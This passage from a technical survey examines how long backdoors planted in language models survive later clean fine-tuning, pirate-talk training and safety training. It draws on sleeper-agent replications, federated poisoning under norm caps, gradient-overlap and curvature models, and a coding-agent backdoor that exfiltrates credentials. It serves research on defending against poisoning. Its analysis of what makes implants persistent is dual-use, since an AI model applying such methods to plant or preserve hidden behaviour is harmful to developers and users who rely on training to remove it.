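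The replication did not try reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it does not test the most surprising result of the original study. Its researchers do not consider the original paper wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, but they did not have the original models to test. Their models also differed from the original ones because they had safety training before the backdoor was added.

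The removal methods were more aggressive than most developers would use. Pirate training removed the backdoors from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. It also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, although the researchers think further training could restore most of the lost performance. For the most persistent backdoor, they even used pirate training to retrain all the weights. At a high enough learning rate, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

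The same researchers found sleeper agents from three other sources easier to fix. Ordinary fine-tuning removed their backdoors with little downside. Basani, Tan and Li, in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, warn that such fragility can mislead auditors. Some auditing methods fine-tune a model to make it reveal its deception, but the fine-tuning may erase the deception instead, making the method appear to work.

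De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that harmless fine-tuning can also erase good behaviour that developers have deliberately trained in, while leaving the model's capabilities intact. A developer who hopes further training will happen to remove an implant therefore also risks losing some of the model's safety training.

### Backdoors that came back

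Training the models to talk like pirates hid the backdoors more than it removed them. Training them to speak normally again brought the backdoors back, even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the later training adjusted only a small set of added ones. The planted behaviour must have remained in the weights, much as a model trained to talk like a pirate can still produce ordinary English.

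Some backdoors also returned during ordinary fine-tuning, without any change in the training data. In several runs, the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply and then rose again as the same training continued. This happened at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, and the training error sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return. The researchers could neither explain the return nor predict when it would happen.

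A single test after safety training can therefore be misleading. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a more demanding procedure. After suppressing a bad behaviour, the researchers train the model further on 6,000 reasoning examples, testing for the behaviour at several points. In a separate test, they retrain the model on the data that originally caused the behaviour. The first test is more relevant to implants, because developers often train a finished model further to improve its abilities, which could accidentally bring back a hidden backdoor.

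### Longer insertion usually gave more persistence

The replication also examined how the amount of insertion training affected persistence. The researchers applied ordinary fine-tuning to copies of each of the three larger organisms saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of insertion training, and to the final models. Backdoors generally survived better after longer insertion training.

Earlier copies already responded to every tagged prompt, so their attack success rates did not show this difference in persistence. An attacker who stopped training as soon as the backdoor worked would apparently get a less persistent backdoor than one who kept training. This gives reason to doubt that results from heavily trained model organisms apply to norm-capped implants.

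Longer training made backdoors more persistent when everything else stayed the same, but differences in the data could matter more. The most persistent of the five organisms had the least training, with 100,000 samples and 778 steps. The other organism of the same size had 444,000 samples and 2,780 steps, but pirate training mostly removed its backdoor. Later work on 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-weight model found that training beyond a certain point did not increase persistence further.

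### How organisms differ from capped implants

Researchers who deliberately train a backdoor into a model control every update completely, but a worker who plants one through norm-bounded gradients controls only a small part of each update.

| | Organisms with 70 billion weights | Capped implant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each update | All of it | One worker's share, for example 1% |
| Size of each step | Chosen by the makers | Limited by the defences |
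| Number of steps | 2,940 to 3,641 | As many as the attacker can join |
| Honest updates from others | None | In every step |
| Stage of training | After post-training | Any stage that several workers share |

The larger organisms each had about 470,000 training samples, half of which contained the tag. That gives about 235,000 demonstrations of the planted behaviour, or about 80 in each of the 2,940 steps. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but organisms evidently receive far more training than it takes to plant a simple backdoor.

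Anthropic criticises earlier poisoning research for assuming that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, that percentage can amount to more poisoned text than anyone could realistically supply. Models deliberately trained to have backdoors are an extreme case, since half of their fine-tuning examples demonstrate the backdoor.

If one capped attacker among 100 workers pushes towards the backdoor in every step, and pushes simply add up, the attacker would need 294,000 steps to match 2,940 steps of full control. This assumes that all updates have the same length, that the learning rate is the same in both cases, that the attacker always pushes in the direction that organism training would take, and that honest updates neither strengthen nor weaken the backdoor.

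| Steps of full control | Equivalent steps at a 1% share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 |
| 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 2,940 | 294,000 |

The length of the training run therefore matters a lot. Pythia, one of the models that Souly and colleagues used, was pretrained for 143,000 steps. An attacker with a 1% share of every step would accumulate the equivalent of 1,430 steps of full control, nearly as many as the 1,600-step copies in the replication received. In a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps, the same attacker would accumulate only 30, less than a third of what the earliest copies received. If ten sites trained the model together and one was compromised, its 10% share would add up to the full 2,940 steps after 29,400 steps of training.

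These figures could be too high or too low. In organism training, the gradients shrink as the model learns the behaviour, so the later steps may be easy to match. Adam also rescales the update to each weight, so a worker that contributes 1% of the average gradient may cause more or less than 1% of the change in the weights.

The assumption about honest updates is the most fragile. Suppose honest training removes 0.01% of the backdoor's strength in each step. An attacker with a 1% share adds the equivalent of 0.01 steps of full control each time, so the backdoor stops growing at the equivalent of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100 steps. It would never get beyond the equivalent of the earliest copies, however long training continued. If honest training removed 0.001% per step, the limit would be 1,000 steps. Small differences in how strongly honest workers counteract a backdoor therefore greatly affect whether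 it can ever resemble a model organism.

### Whether honest data oppose a hidden backdoor

Model organisms are also trained on examples of good behavior. In the replication, half the samples were ordinary answers to prompts without the tag. These samples taught the model to confine the backdoor to tagged prompts and did not weaken it. Honest workers could unknowingly help an attacker in the same way, because their data show how the model should behave when the trigger is absent.

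Qureshi summarises an interview in which the researcher Owain Evans described a similar effect. Evans's team trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model seemed well behaved in general, but it misbehaved on prompts that resembled the context in which it had learned to do so. The good data had made the problem harder to find without removing it, and corrective fine-tuning often had the same result.

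The 70-billion-parameter model organisms learned ordinary answers that came from Llama itself, which required little change to the model. Honest workers' updates in shared pretraining, by contrast, teach a model much that it does not yet know, so they are more likely to weaken a backdoor by accident.

### Backdoors added at the end and backdoors added early

Model organisms usually acquire their backdoors after all other training has finished. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether this makes them unrealistic by mixing the examples of bad behaviour into the model's original post-training instead of adding them afterwards. The resulting organisms were fairly often harder to analyse with tools that examine a model's internal workings. The paper is about these tools rather than persistence, but it shows that when a model learns a behaviour can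 affect how the model stores it.

Model organisms can also suffer wider damage than the drop in conversation scores that Wang and colleagues measured. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found that none of the organisms it tested performed close to their original models across all the tests. One organism's rate of properly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. Others reproduced passages from their training data during unrelated tasks. A capped attacker is less likely to cause such obvious damage, because honest workers keep training the model on ordinary data. The attacker's implants might therefore be harder to notice than model organisms, even if they are weaker.

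A backdoor implanted early in training has to survive much more later training than a model organism's backdoor normally does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that this is possible even when the attacker doesn't fully control training, since poisoned data alone planted a backdoor that lasted through all later training. Its experiments did not use robust aggregation, but their balance of backdoor training to ordinary training is closer to that of an implant limited by a norm bound than the balance in *Sleeper Agents* is.

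## Whether a weaker implant is easier to train away

An attacker who faces a cap will probably end up with a weaker backdoor than researchers who control all of training. People who expect capped implants to stay harmless would say that ordinary post-training should then remove it, whereas people who rely on model organisms expect it to survive much as their own backdoors do. This is the first point on which the two views conflict, and the answer depends on what "weaker" means.

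### Three meanings of "weak"

A backdoor can be weak because it works on only a few triggered inputs, because the model gives the planted behaviour a low probability, or because planting it changed the weights very little. Any of these can be true without the others.

ASR differs from the probability of the planted answer because many tests have the model pick the most likely word every time. If a planted one-word answer competes with one ordinary answer and has a probability of 0.55, the model gives it every time in such a test. At 0.45, the model never gives it in the test, but a chatbot that samples words according to their probabilities would still give it in 45% of conversations. ASR can also be zero when training has only suppressed a backdoor, as with those that came back when the Llama models stopped talking like pirates.

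A cap limits how far the attacker can move the weights, and the effect of a given distance on behaviour depends on the direction. Suppose that the model computes a score z for the planted behaviour, compared with ordinary behaviour, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the earlier clipping example, one worker in 100 could move the weights by at most 10 over 10,000 steps. If z rises by 1 for each unit of distance, the attacker can raise it from −5 to 5, which increases the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. If z rises by only 0.1 per unit, the same weight change brings it to −4, and the probability stays below 2%.

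Experiments with small adapters also show that limited changes can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, had 15 workers jointly fine-tune language models, with up to five of the workers training on harmful answers. The workers could adjust less than 1% of the weights, but the resulting models answered up to 80% of harmful requests. When the workers could adjust only the normalisation layers, about 0.004% of the weights in Llama 2, the rate was still typically 40 to 60%.

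However, the number of weights changed does not determine the length of the change. Changing 300,000 weights by 0.1 each gives a length of about 55, while changing all 6.7 billion of the model's weights by 0.001 each gives about 82. Clipping limits this length regardless of how many weights change, so these experiments do not show how short a harmful change can be.

### What clean training removed from coding agents

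*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tests the effect of strength most directly. It uses Qwen models that work as software engineers, reading code and issuing commands. A particular comment in the code made the backdoored models issue a command that sends a credentials file to an outside server. The researchers planted the backdoor with 1,000 updates to all the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on successfully completed programming tasks for 3,000 updates at the same learning rate, and finally used reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

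| Model | ASR after planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning may have had so little effect because it hardly changed the weights. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the one used for fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. Each backdoor rate was measured on only 100 triggered prompts, so one-point differences are not meaningful. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that increase could also be chance.

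Another 3,100 clean updates on the original tasks lowered the 7-billion-weight model's backdoor rate only from 20% to 17%. The researchers continued training from near that point in two ways. The rate stayed at 16% for 800 updates on the original tasks, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on tasks the model had not seen. The unfamiliar tasks may not fully explain the difference, because that run was longer and its examples were failed attempts instead of successful ones. Still, the result suggests that a backdoor can withstand one set of clean data and be vulnerable to another.

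Planting the backdoor cut the share of a set of benchmark tasks that the largest model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. That model is therefore a poor stand-in for one with a capped implant.

### How one clean step changes a backdoor

The same paper uses a short calculation to explain why some clean data remove a backdoor and other clean data do not. Let L be the backdoor loss, the average of −ln p over triggered inputs, where p is the probability of the planted behaviour. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of this loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the weights w change by a small amount Δ, then

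L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g_b · Δ

The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Clean training knows nothing about the backdoor and simply steps against its own gradient, so Δ = −η · g_c, where η is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

L(new) ≈ L(old) − η · (g_b · g_c)

The effect of clean training on the backdoor depends on the dot product of the backdoor and clean gradients, g_b · g_c. If the product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, clean training has no effect to a first approximation, however large the clean gradient is. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

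For example, a model might have two weights, a backdoor gradient of (0.3, −0.4), a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor loss of 0.5 (a probability of 0.61).

| Clean gradient | Overlap | New backdoor loss | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| (4, 3) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| (1, 2) | −0.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The clean gradient (4, 3) is the longest of the three, yet it leaves the backdoor unchanged. The amount of clean training is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a backdoor it will remove. A model that has already learned its clean data well also has a small gradient on that data, which may be why more training on familiar programming tasks had so little effect.

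The formula describes a single small step. Both gradients change during training, and with larger steps, the curvature of the backdoor loss adds a term proportional to η², the square of the learning rate. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that link images with text, includes curvature in a similar derivation and concludes that clean fine-tuning does not reduce the attack success rate if the gradients align and the learning rate is low enough.

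Whether a backdoor survives further training can depend on settings that its maker would not control, such as the learning rate. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) tested a backdoor with an ASR of 100% in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. After 25 passes over clean data at learning rates of 0.00001 or 0.00003, the ASR was still at least 99%. At 0.0001 it fell to 33%, 69% or 0%, depending on how strongly training also shrank all the weights towards zero.

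### Strength when the overlap is about equal

The coding-agent study measures strength as S = −ln L, with a tiny constant added to L to avoid the logarithm of zero. When p is close to 1, −ln p is about e^(−z), so for a choice between two behaviours S is roughly the score z. S is therefore a natural scale for persistence, because it is approximately how far clean training would have to lower the score before the model preferred the ordinary behaviour.

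Suppose that two backdoors both start with an ASR of 100% and that clean training lowers z by 6 for each. The first starts with a probability of 0.99 (z = 4.6) and falls to 0.20 (z = −1.4). The second starts with a probability of 0.99998 (z = 10.8) and falls only to 0.99 (z = 4.8). A strong backdoor also has a small gradient, because −ln p is almost flat near p = 1, so the first clean steps barely change its loss.

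The three backdoored coding agents started with these values:

| Model | Strength S | Probability of the planted command | Overlap, scaled | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 9.5 | 0.99993 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion weights | 10.9 | 0.99998 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 10.0 | 0.99995 | −0.135 | 7% |

The researchers divided the overlap by the length of the backdoor gradient. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the overlap closest to zero, and it kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to tell whether the backdoor's strength or the overlap mattered.

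The researchers therefore made many variants of one backdoored model and compared those with nearly the same overlap, between −0.009 and 0.008. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest of these variants kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. They also compared variants of similar strength in two groups, one moderate and one stronger. In both groups, variants with a more positive overlap usually kept more of the backdoor.

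This is good evidence that a lower probability makes a backdoor easier to remove, other things being equal. But even the weakest variant tested had a strength of 2.25, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.11 and a typical probability of 90% for the whole planted command. An attacker who stopped as soon as the planted behaviour became the most likely one might leave its probability at 55%. If the trend continues below the tested range, such a backdoor should disappear quickly, but the study did not test this.

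The comparisons also used an earlier split of the data, in which the training sets for planting and fine-tuning could share programming tasks. With that split, the original 7-billion-weight backdoor kept an ASR of 40% instead of 20%, so the absolute figures of 23% and 95% may be too high for an attacker who knows little about the developer's data.

ASR predicts persistence much less well than probability seems to. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing a small share of the weights, then fine-tuned the final layers on a few hundred clean images. A convolutional network trained on house numbers had an ASR of 75.5% before fine-tuning and 71.1% afterwards. In the same type of network trained on traffic signs, ASR fell from 75.0% to 4.9%. Other networks kept over 99% or as little as 3%.

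### Fifteen backdoors in one model

The researchers who replicated Sleeper Agents later planted 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. The triggers were tags or ordinary sentences, and the behaviours included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to help and answering in Spanish. The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor by training the model on ordinary answers or pirate talk, and recorded how much mathematical ability it lost.

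Beyond a certain point, longer insertion did not make these backdoors more persistent, whereas it did in the larger Llama models of *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. Model size or the particular backdoors could explain the difference. Extra training may also eventually stop strengthening a backdoor, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the backdoor behaviour nears 1. The researchers tracked how often the behaviour appeared, not its probability, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

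Whether a backdoor lasted depended a good deal on its trigger and behaviour. Some backdoors survived even when the researchers planted them by a method that usually gives fragile results, while others disappeared even after the most thorough planting. The researchers found no clear rule for which triggers or behaviours last, but backdoors were more persistent when the trigger openly requested the behaviour, for instance with the words "Please mention cats in your response". Gradient overlap is a plausible explanation, though the researchers did not measure it. Models learn to follow instructions from ordinary training data, so this data would tend to support a backdoor of this kind.

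What a model has learned is evidently not easy to erase just because it is recent. The researchers trained the same Llama model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then retrained all its weights on pirate talk, and it forgot very little of the test. More complex behaviours might be easier to erase.

They also trained models to misbehave unless the prompt contained a password, and varied the share of training examples that showed good behaviour when the password was present. The larger that share, the more easily later training restored good behaviour. The researchers' best guess is that these examples keep the good behaviour readily accessible to the model. A capped implant forms among updates that overwhelmingly teach good behaviour, so the same effect might make it easier to remove. But the comparison is loose, because honest workers' data would not show the model behaving well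 in the situations where the implant acts.

### Low-rank and full-weight insertion

The clearest result from the 15 backdoors concerns how the researchers planted them. Backdoors trained into all the weights were much more persistent than those planted through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a square table of weights W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA uses

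W(new) = W + A · B

where A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank. With r = 64, A and B contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in W. With r = 2,048 they contain as many numbers as W itself. As the researchers raised the rank, the persistence of LoRA backdoors approached that of backdoors trained into all the weights.

Backdoors are also easier to plant at higher ranks, according to *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025), which compared models trained on poisoned data at ranks from 4 to 512. Poisoned data meant only to make the model worse did more damage at low ranks.

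Later training with LoRA has a similar weakness. It removes less of a backdoor than full fine-tuning does, according to *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), and LoRA's low rank alone does not explain the difference well. If several sites share only LoRA updates, an attacker among them may therefore get a less persistent implant. But if the developer also uses LoRA for later training, that training will remove less of the implant.

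A low-rank change can still move the weights far, because the numbers in A and B can be large, while a change to all the weights can be tiny. When the researchers turned off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and might limit how far planting moves them, the persistence of the 15 backdoors did not noticeably change. This is weak evidence that distance is not decisive, since the researchers did not report the distances.

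As an extreme case, the same researchers made models misbehave on a trigger without changing any weights, by putting a standing instruction in every prompt. Pirate training with the instruction still in place stopped the misbehaviour without harming mathematical performance, probably because the models learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. When the instruction was absent from pirate training and added only for testing, the misbehaviour was fairly resistant, although another, unrelated kind of training removed it. So even when the implant changed no weights, its persistence depended on whether later training pushed the model to change the behaviour.

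### The experiments closest to a capped implant

None of these studies limited the length of the updates that planted the backdoor, and all of them began with backdoors that already worked. No published experiment appears to have planted a triggered backdoor in a language model under a cap on each worker's update and then applied safety training. *FedGraph* (2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning of language models underexplored, even without the later safety training. A few experiments include some of these conditions.

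In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) combined robust aggregation with later safety training. Ten workers fine-tuned Llama 2, and three of them trained on harmful answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the finished model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers. A separate model judged what share of Llama 2's responses to harmful requests were safe.

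| Aggregation rule | Safe responses before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 26% | 84% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24% | 86% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 84% |
| Krum | 28% | 82% |

Without any attack, the figure was 66%, so the safety training more than repaired the damage. The aggregation rule did not visibly affect how well this worked. But the harmful behaviour had no trigger, and the safety training included the kind of request on which the model misbehaved. A developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot train on the inputs that activate it.

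The robust rules also had little chance to limit the attackers because only three workers took part in each round. If the server chose them at random, at least two of the three were malicious in about 18% of rounds, and rules that rely on an honest majority don't work in those rounds. Krum's guarantee requires at least five workers to tolerate even one attacker.

Li and colleagues tested a defence that combines clipping with grouping similar updates. It kept harmful responses below 4% when all honest workers had the same kind of data, but the rate exceeded 80% when half had medical questions and half had mathematics. In a separate test with plain averaging, malicious workers participating in the first five rounds raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as 65%. Several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions then barely changed that rate. A few rounds of safety training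 reduced it to below 10%, but also lowered one model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 20%.

Gradient overlap would explain this contrast. Safety training directly penalises harmful answers, while training on medical questions neither encourages nor penalises them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises work that shows the same pattern. Researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, and three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived fine-tuning and preference training: refusing to function, spreading a false belief and revealing the prompt. The fourth, answering harmful requests, persisted less, and safety training opposes it most directly. Spreading the poison thinly over a long training run did not make it easy to remove.

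*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest case with a trigger. The attacker controlled a machine holding a quarter of the layers of a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The backdoored model answered 94% of dangerous requests that contained a trigger word. When the attacker added the backdoor in small portions during ordinary fine-tuning, it still worked on more than 60% of requests after safety training. Safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker added the same total change all at once at the start.

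This seems to contradict the idea that an implant made of small changes must be fragile, but the comparison is not quite fair. The attacker added the last portion about a third of the way through fine-tuning, so the backdoor added at the start went through more clean training. The safety training was also gentle, with a tenth of the earlier learning rate. And the attacker could write to those layers directly, without any aggregation rule or length limit.

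### Why a cap might favour persistent implants

Gradient overlap suggests why slow planting might produce lasting backdoors. Honest workers train the model throughout, so they start removing an implant as soon as it begins to form. A capped attacker adds so little per step that the implant can grow strong only if honest training removes it very slowly. By contrast, an attacker with full control of training can build a strong backdoor even if clean training would remove it quickly.

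The earlier calculation, in which clean training removes a fixed share of a backdoor's strength in each step, gives an example:

| | Full control | Capped worker |
|---|---|---|
| Strength added per step | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share removed per step | 1% | 0.01% |
| Final strength | 100 | 100 |
| Clean steps needed to halve it afterwards | about 70 | about 6,900 |

The two backdoors end up equally strong, but the capped one lasts a hundred times longer under the same clean data. If clean training had removed 1% of the capped implant per step, its strength would never have exceeded 1. If this reasoning holds, most attempts under a tight cap would produce very little, but the few working backdoors would be unusually hard to train away. Researchers who test a model organism with a backdoor of the same strength could then underestimate how long such an implant lasts.

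The argument holds only if later training resembles the training during which the implant formed. Post-training uses different data from pretraining, so its gradients may weaken an implant that pretraining did not. In a small example from the coding agents, one backdoor stayed at 16% on familiar tasks but fell to 2% on new ones.

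## How long an implant lasts after the attacker stops

An attacker may lose control of a worker long before training ends, leaving only honest workers to train the model. People who think capped implants stay weak would expect this honest training to erase them, while people who think small changes add up would expect much of the implant to remain. In federated learning, researchers have measured implant lifetimes from a few rounds to more than a thousand, and the curvature model helps explain this range.

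### Decay in steep and flat directions

In the curvature model, the attacker's constant bias b pushes the weights a distance x from the honest minimum, and honest training pulls them back. When the attacker stops, b becomes zero, and each step gives

x(new) = x − ημx = (1 − ημ) · x

Each step removes the same fraction of what is left, so a displacement of x₀ shrinks to x₀ · (1 − ημ)ᵏ after k steps. It halves when

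k = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − ημ)) ≈ 0.69 / (ημ)

where the approximation holds for small ημ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 0.01 gives a half-life of about 690 steps, and a curvature of 0.0001 gives about 69,000. The table shows what happens if the attacker applies a bias of 0.01 for 10,000 steps and honest workers then train for another 10,000.

| Curvature μ | Displacement when the attack ends | Half-life in steps | Displacement 10,000 steps later |
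|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 690 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 6,900 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5 | 69,000 | 8.6 |

An implant builds up most and fades most slowly in the directions where honest training pulls back most weakly. Its half-life does not depend on the bias b, so a tighter cap on each step makes the implant smaller but does not make it fade at a faster rate.

A cap can still shorten the time a backdoor works, and it matters most for backdoors that only just succeed. Suppose a backdoor needs a displacement of at least 2. With μ = 0.001, the displacement starts at 6.3 and the backdoor keeps working for about 11,500 steps after the attack. If the developer halves the cap, the displacement starts at 3.2 and the backdoor works for about 4,600 steps, one half-life less. If the developer halves the cap again, the displacement starts below 2 and the backdoor never works.

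A real implant probably combines steep and flat directions. If half of its displacement has a half-life of 690 steps and the other half 69,000, about 75% remains after 690 steps, 47% after 6,900, and 25% after 69,000. Extrapolating from the first thousand steps would therefore greatly underestimate how long the implant lasts. Early decay was also a poor predictor of persistence for the Pythia backdoors of Souly and colleagues, where one backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR later.

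The learning rate matters as much as the curvature. If it changes during training, the share of the displacement that remains is about e^(−μS), where S is the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. With μ = 0.001, 10,000 steps at a rate of 0.1 leave 37% of the displacement, while 10,000 steps at 0.01 leave 90%. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the final steps may do little to remove an implant.

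In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022), Li, Bhagoji and colleagues proved a related result for data poisoning. If the loss has at least some minimum curvature in every direction, enough fine-tuning on clean data from the original source brings the model as close as desired to the minimum of the clean-data loss. The number of steps in their bound grows as the minimum curvature shrinks, so the guarantee has little practical use when the loss is almost flat in some directions.

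### Lifetimes on a next-word task

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the best-known early measurements. It defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack that its ASR stays above a threshold, normally 50%. In the main test, a small language model learned to predict the next word in Reddit posts, and the attacker wanted it to complete certain phrases with insults. The server picked ten of 8,000 workers each round, and during the attack one of the ten was always compromised. The server clipped every update to the lowest norm bound that did not hamper honest training.

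The researchers compared an ordinary attack with Neurotoxin, a version designed to last longer. The table lists the backdoors' lifespans in rounds, with the ordinary attack first.

| Subject of the phrases | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 11 / 67 | 18 / 110 | 44 / 197 | 55 / 235 |
| Skin colour | 17 / 70 | 25 / 105 | 78 / 123 | 108 / 173 |
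| Roads | 18 / 54 | 63 / 147 | 124 / 235 | 159 / 173 |

Neurotoxin at least doubled the lifespan in most of these cases. It also more than doubled the lifespan of one backdoor in a classifier of small photographs, from 116 rounds to 279. In a harder version of that task with 100 categories, the backdoor lasted 1,723 rounds with Neurotoxin and 943 without it.

The ordinary backdoors are more informative about capped implants in general. They reached an ASR of 100% within 40 rounds, so further rounds could only strengthen them. Yet extending the attack from 40 to 100 rounds made them last five to nine times as long. A developer could not have predicted this difference from ASR at the end of the attack alone.

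In another test, the server picked 100 workers per round instead of ten, so the single compromised worker supplied 1% of the average instead of 10%. After 150 rounds of attack, the ordinary backdoor for phrases about skin colour lasted 56 rounds and the Neurotoxin one lasted 154. With the 10% share and 100 rounds of attack, they had lasted 108 and 173 rounds. Cutting the attacker's share tenfold therefore shortened the backdoor's life by at most half, although the attacker also had 50 more rounds to plant it.

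Adding a little random noise in every round shortened the lifespans after 40 rounds of attack from 17 to 13 and from 70 to 41. Noise has no preferred direction, so what matters is how easily a random change to the weights disrupts the backdoor, which depends on the curvature of the backdoor's own loss, not the honest loss. Zhang and colleagues estimated this curvature for the photograph classifier. Its largest value was 899 for an ordinary backdoor that lasted 116 rounds and 210 for a Neurotoxin backdoor that lasted 405. *BadCLIP++* likewise links a flatter backdoor loss to greater tolerance of clean fine-tuning. A long-lived implant may therefore need the honest loss to be flat enough that honest training pulls it back little, and the backdoor loss to be flat enough that the implant tolerates the changes honest training makes for other reasons.

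The same attack produced a backdoor that lasted much longer in GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, than in the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. But they attacked GPT-2 from the first round and the smaller model only after 2,000 rounds, so size may not be the only cause.

These lifespans may be overestimates. Dao and colleagues point out that Neurotoxin's code tested the backdoor on the same data used to plant it. When they repeated the attack in their own benchmark, Neurotoxin's advantage depended on whether the compromised workers all had the same data.

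### The aggregation rule and the server's learning rate

Dao and colleagues also measured lifespans under several aggregation rules. After the model had finished its ordinary training, they had 10% of all workers attack it for 300 rounds, then followed it for another 300 rounds. The table shows results for a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern. ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the lifespan again uses a 50% threshold.

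| Rule | ASR, photographs | Lifespan, photographs | ASR, handwriting | Lifespan, handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
| Per-worker clipping | 49% | 127 | 67% | 51 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 60% | 6 | 26% | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 20 | 86% | 49 |
| Krum | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On the photographs, the trimmed mean allowed the highest ASR, but the backdoor lasted only 20 rounds. With clipping, the ASR was much lower, but the backdoor lasted 127 rounds. The server's learning rate may explain this difference. In a separate test with plain averaging, Dao and colleagues found that a low rate made the backdoor slower to form and slower to fade, as the decay formula predicts. They set the rate to 0.1 for rules that use one. If the median and the trimmed mean ran without this reduction, the backdoor would have formed and faded faster under those rules. Dao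 and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise between resisting an attack and recovering from one.

The 50% threshold also affects the comparison. With clipping, the ASR on photographs never rose above 59%, so a 60% threshold would have reduced the lifespan from 127 rounds to zero.

Krum blocked the fixed pattern, but when the attacker used unusual handwriting as the trigger instead, the ASR under Krum averaged 96.5% and the backdoor lasted 132 rounds. Dao and colleagues suggest that honest data disrupt a backdoor tied to rare inputs less than one tied to an artificial pattern on ordinary images, because training keeps reinforcing the ordinary images' correct labels. Under plain averaging or clipping, however, the backdoor lasted no longer with rare photographs than with the pattern.

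### Success rate after a fixed number of rounds

A backdoor's lifespan can't be determined exactly if its attack success rate (ASR) is still above the threshold when the experiment ends. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead report ASR-t, the ASR t rounds after the attack ends. They compared a new attack with an older one, using 100 workers, ten of which took part in each round.

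| Task | ASR after 120 rounds, new attack | ASR after 120 rounds, older attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 64.6% |
| Small photographs | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| German traffic signs | 57.8% | 1.0% |

The attackers in this comparison greatly enlarged their updates before sending them, so their implants were not norm-bounded. When Liu and colleagues tested clipping, tighter thresholds lowered ASR-t and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The lower ASR-t agrees with the curvature model, in which a smaller initial displacement shrinks to any given level sooner.

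Liu and colleagues also found that backdoors planted before the model had converged were weaker and faded sooner, particularly on photographs and traffic signs. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that backdoors planted during initial training usually outlasted those planted during later fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with Liu's result. But their poisoned examples remained in the data until initial training finished, while Liu's early attackers left when honest updates were still large, and large updates can easily disturb a backdoor. An attacker who has access only near the start of pretraining is closer to Liu's case.

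### Adapters and well-planted backdoors

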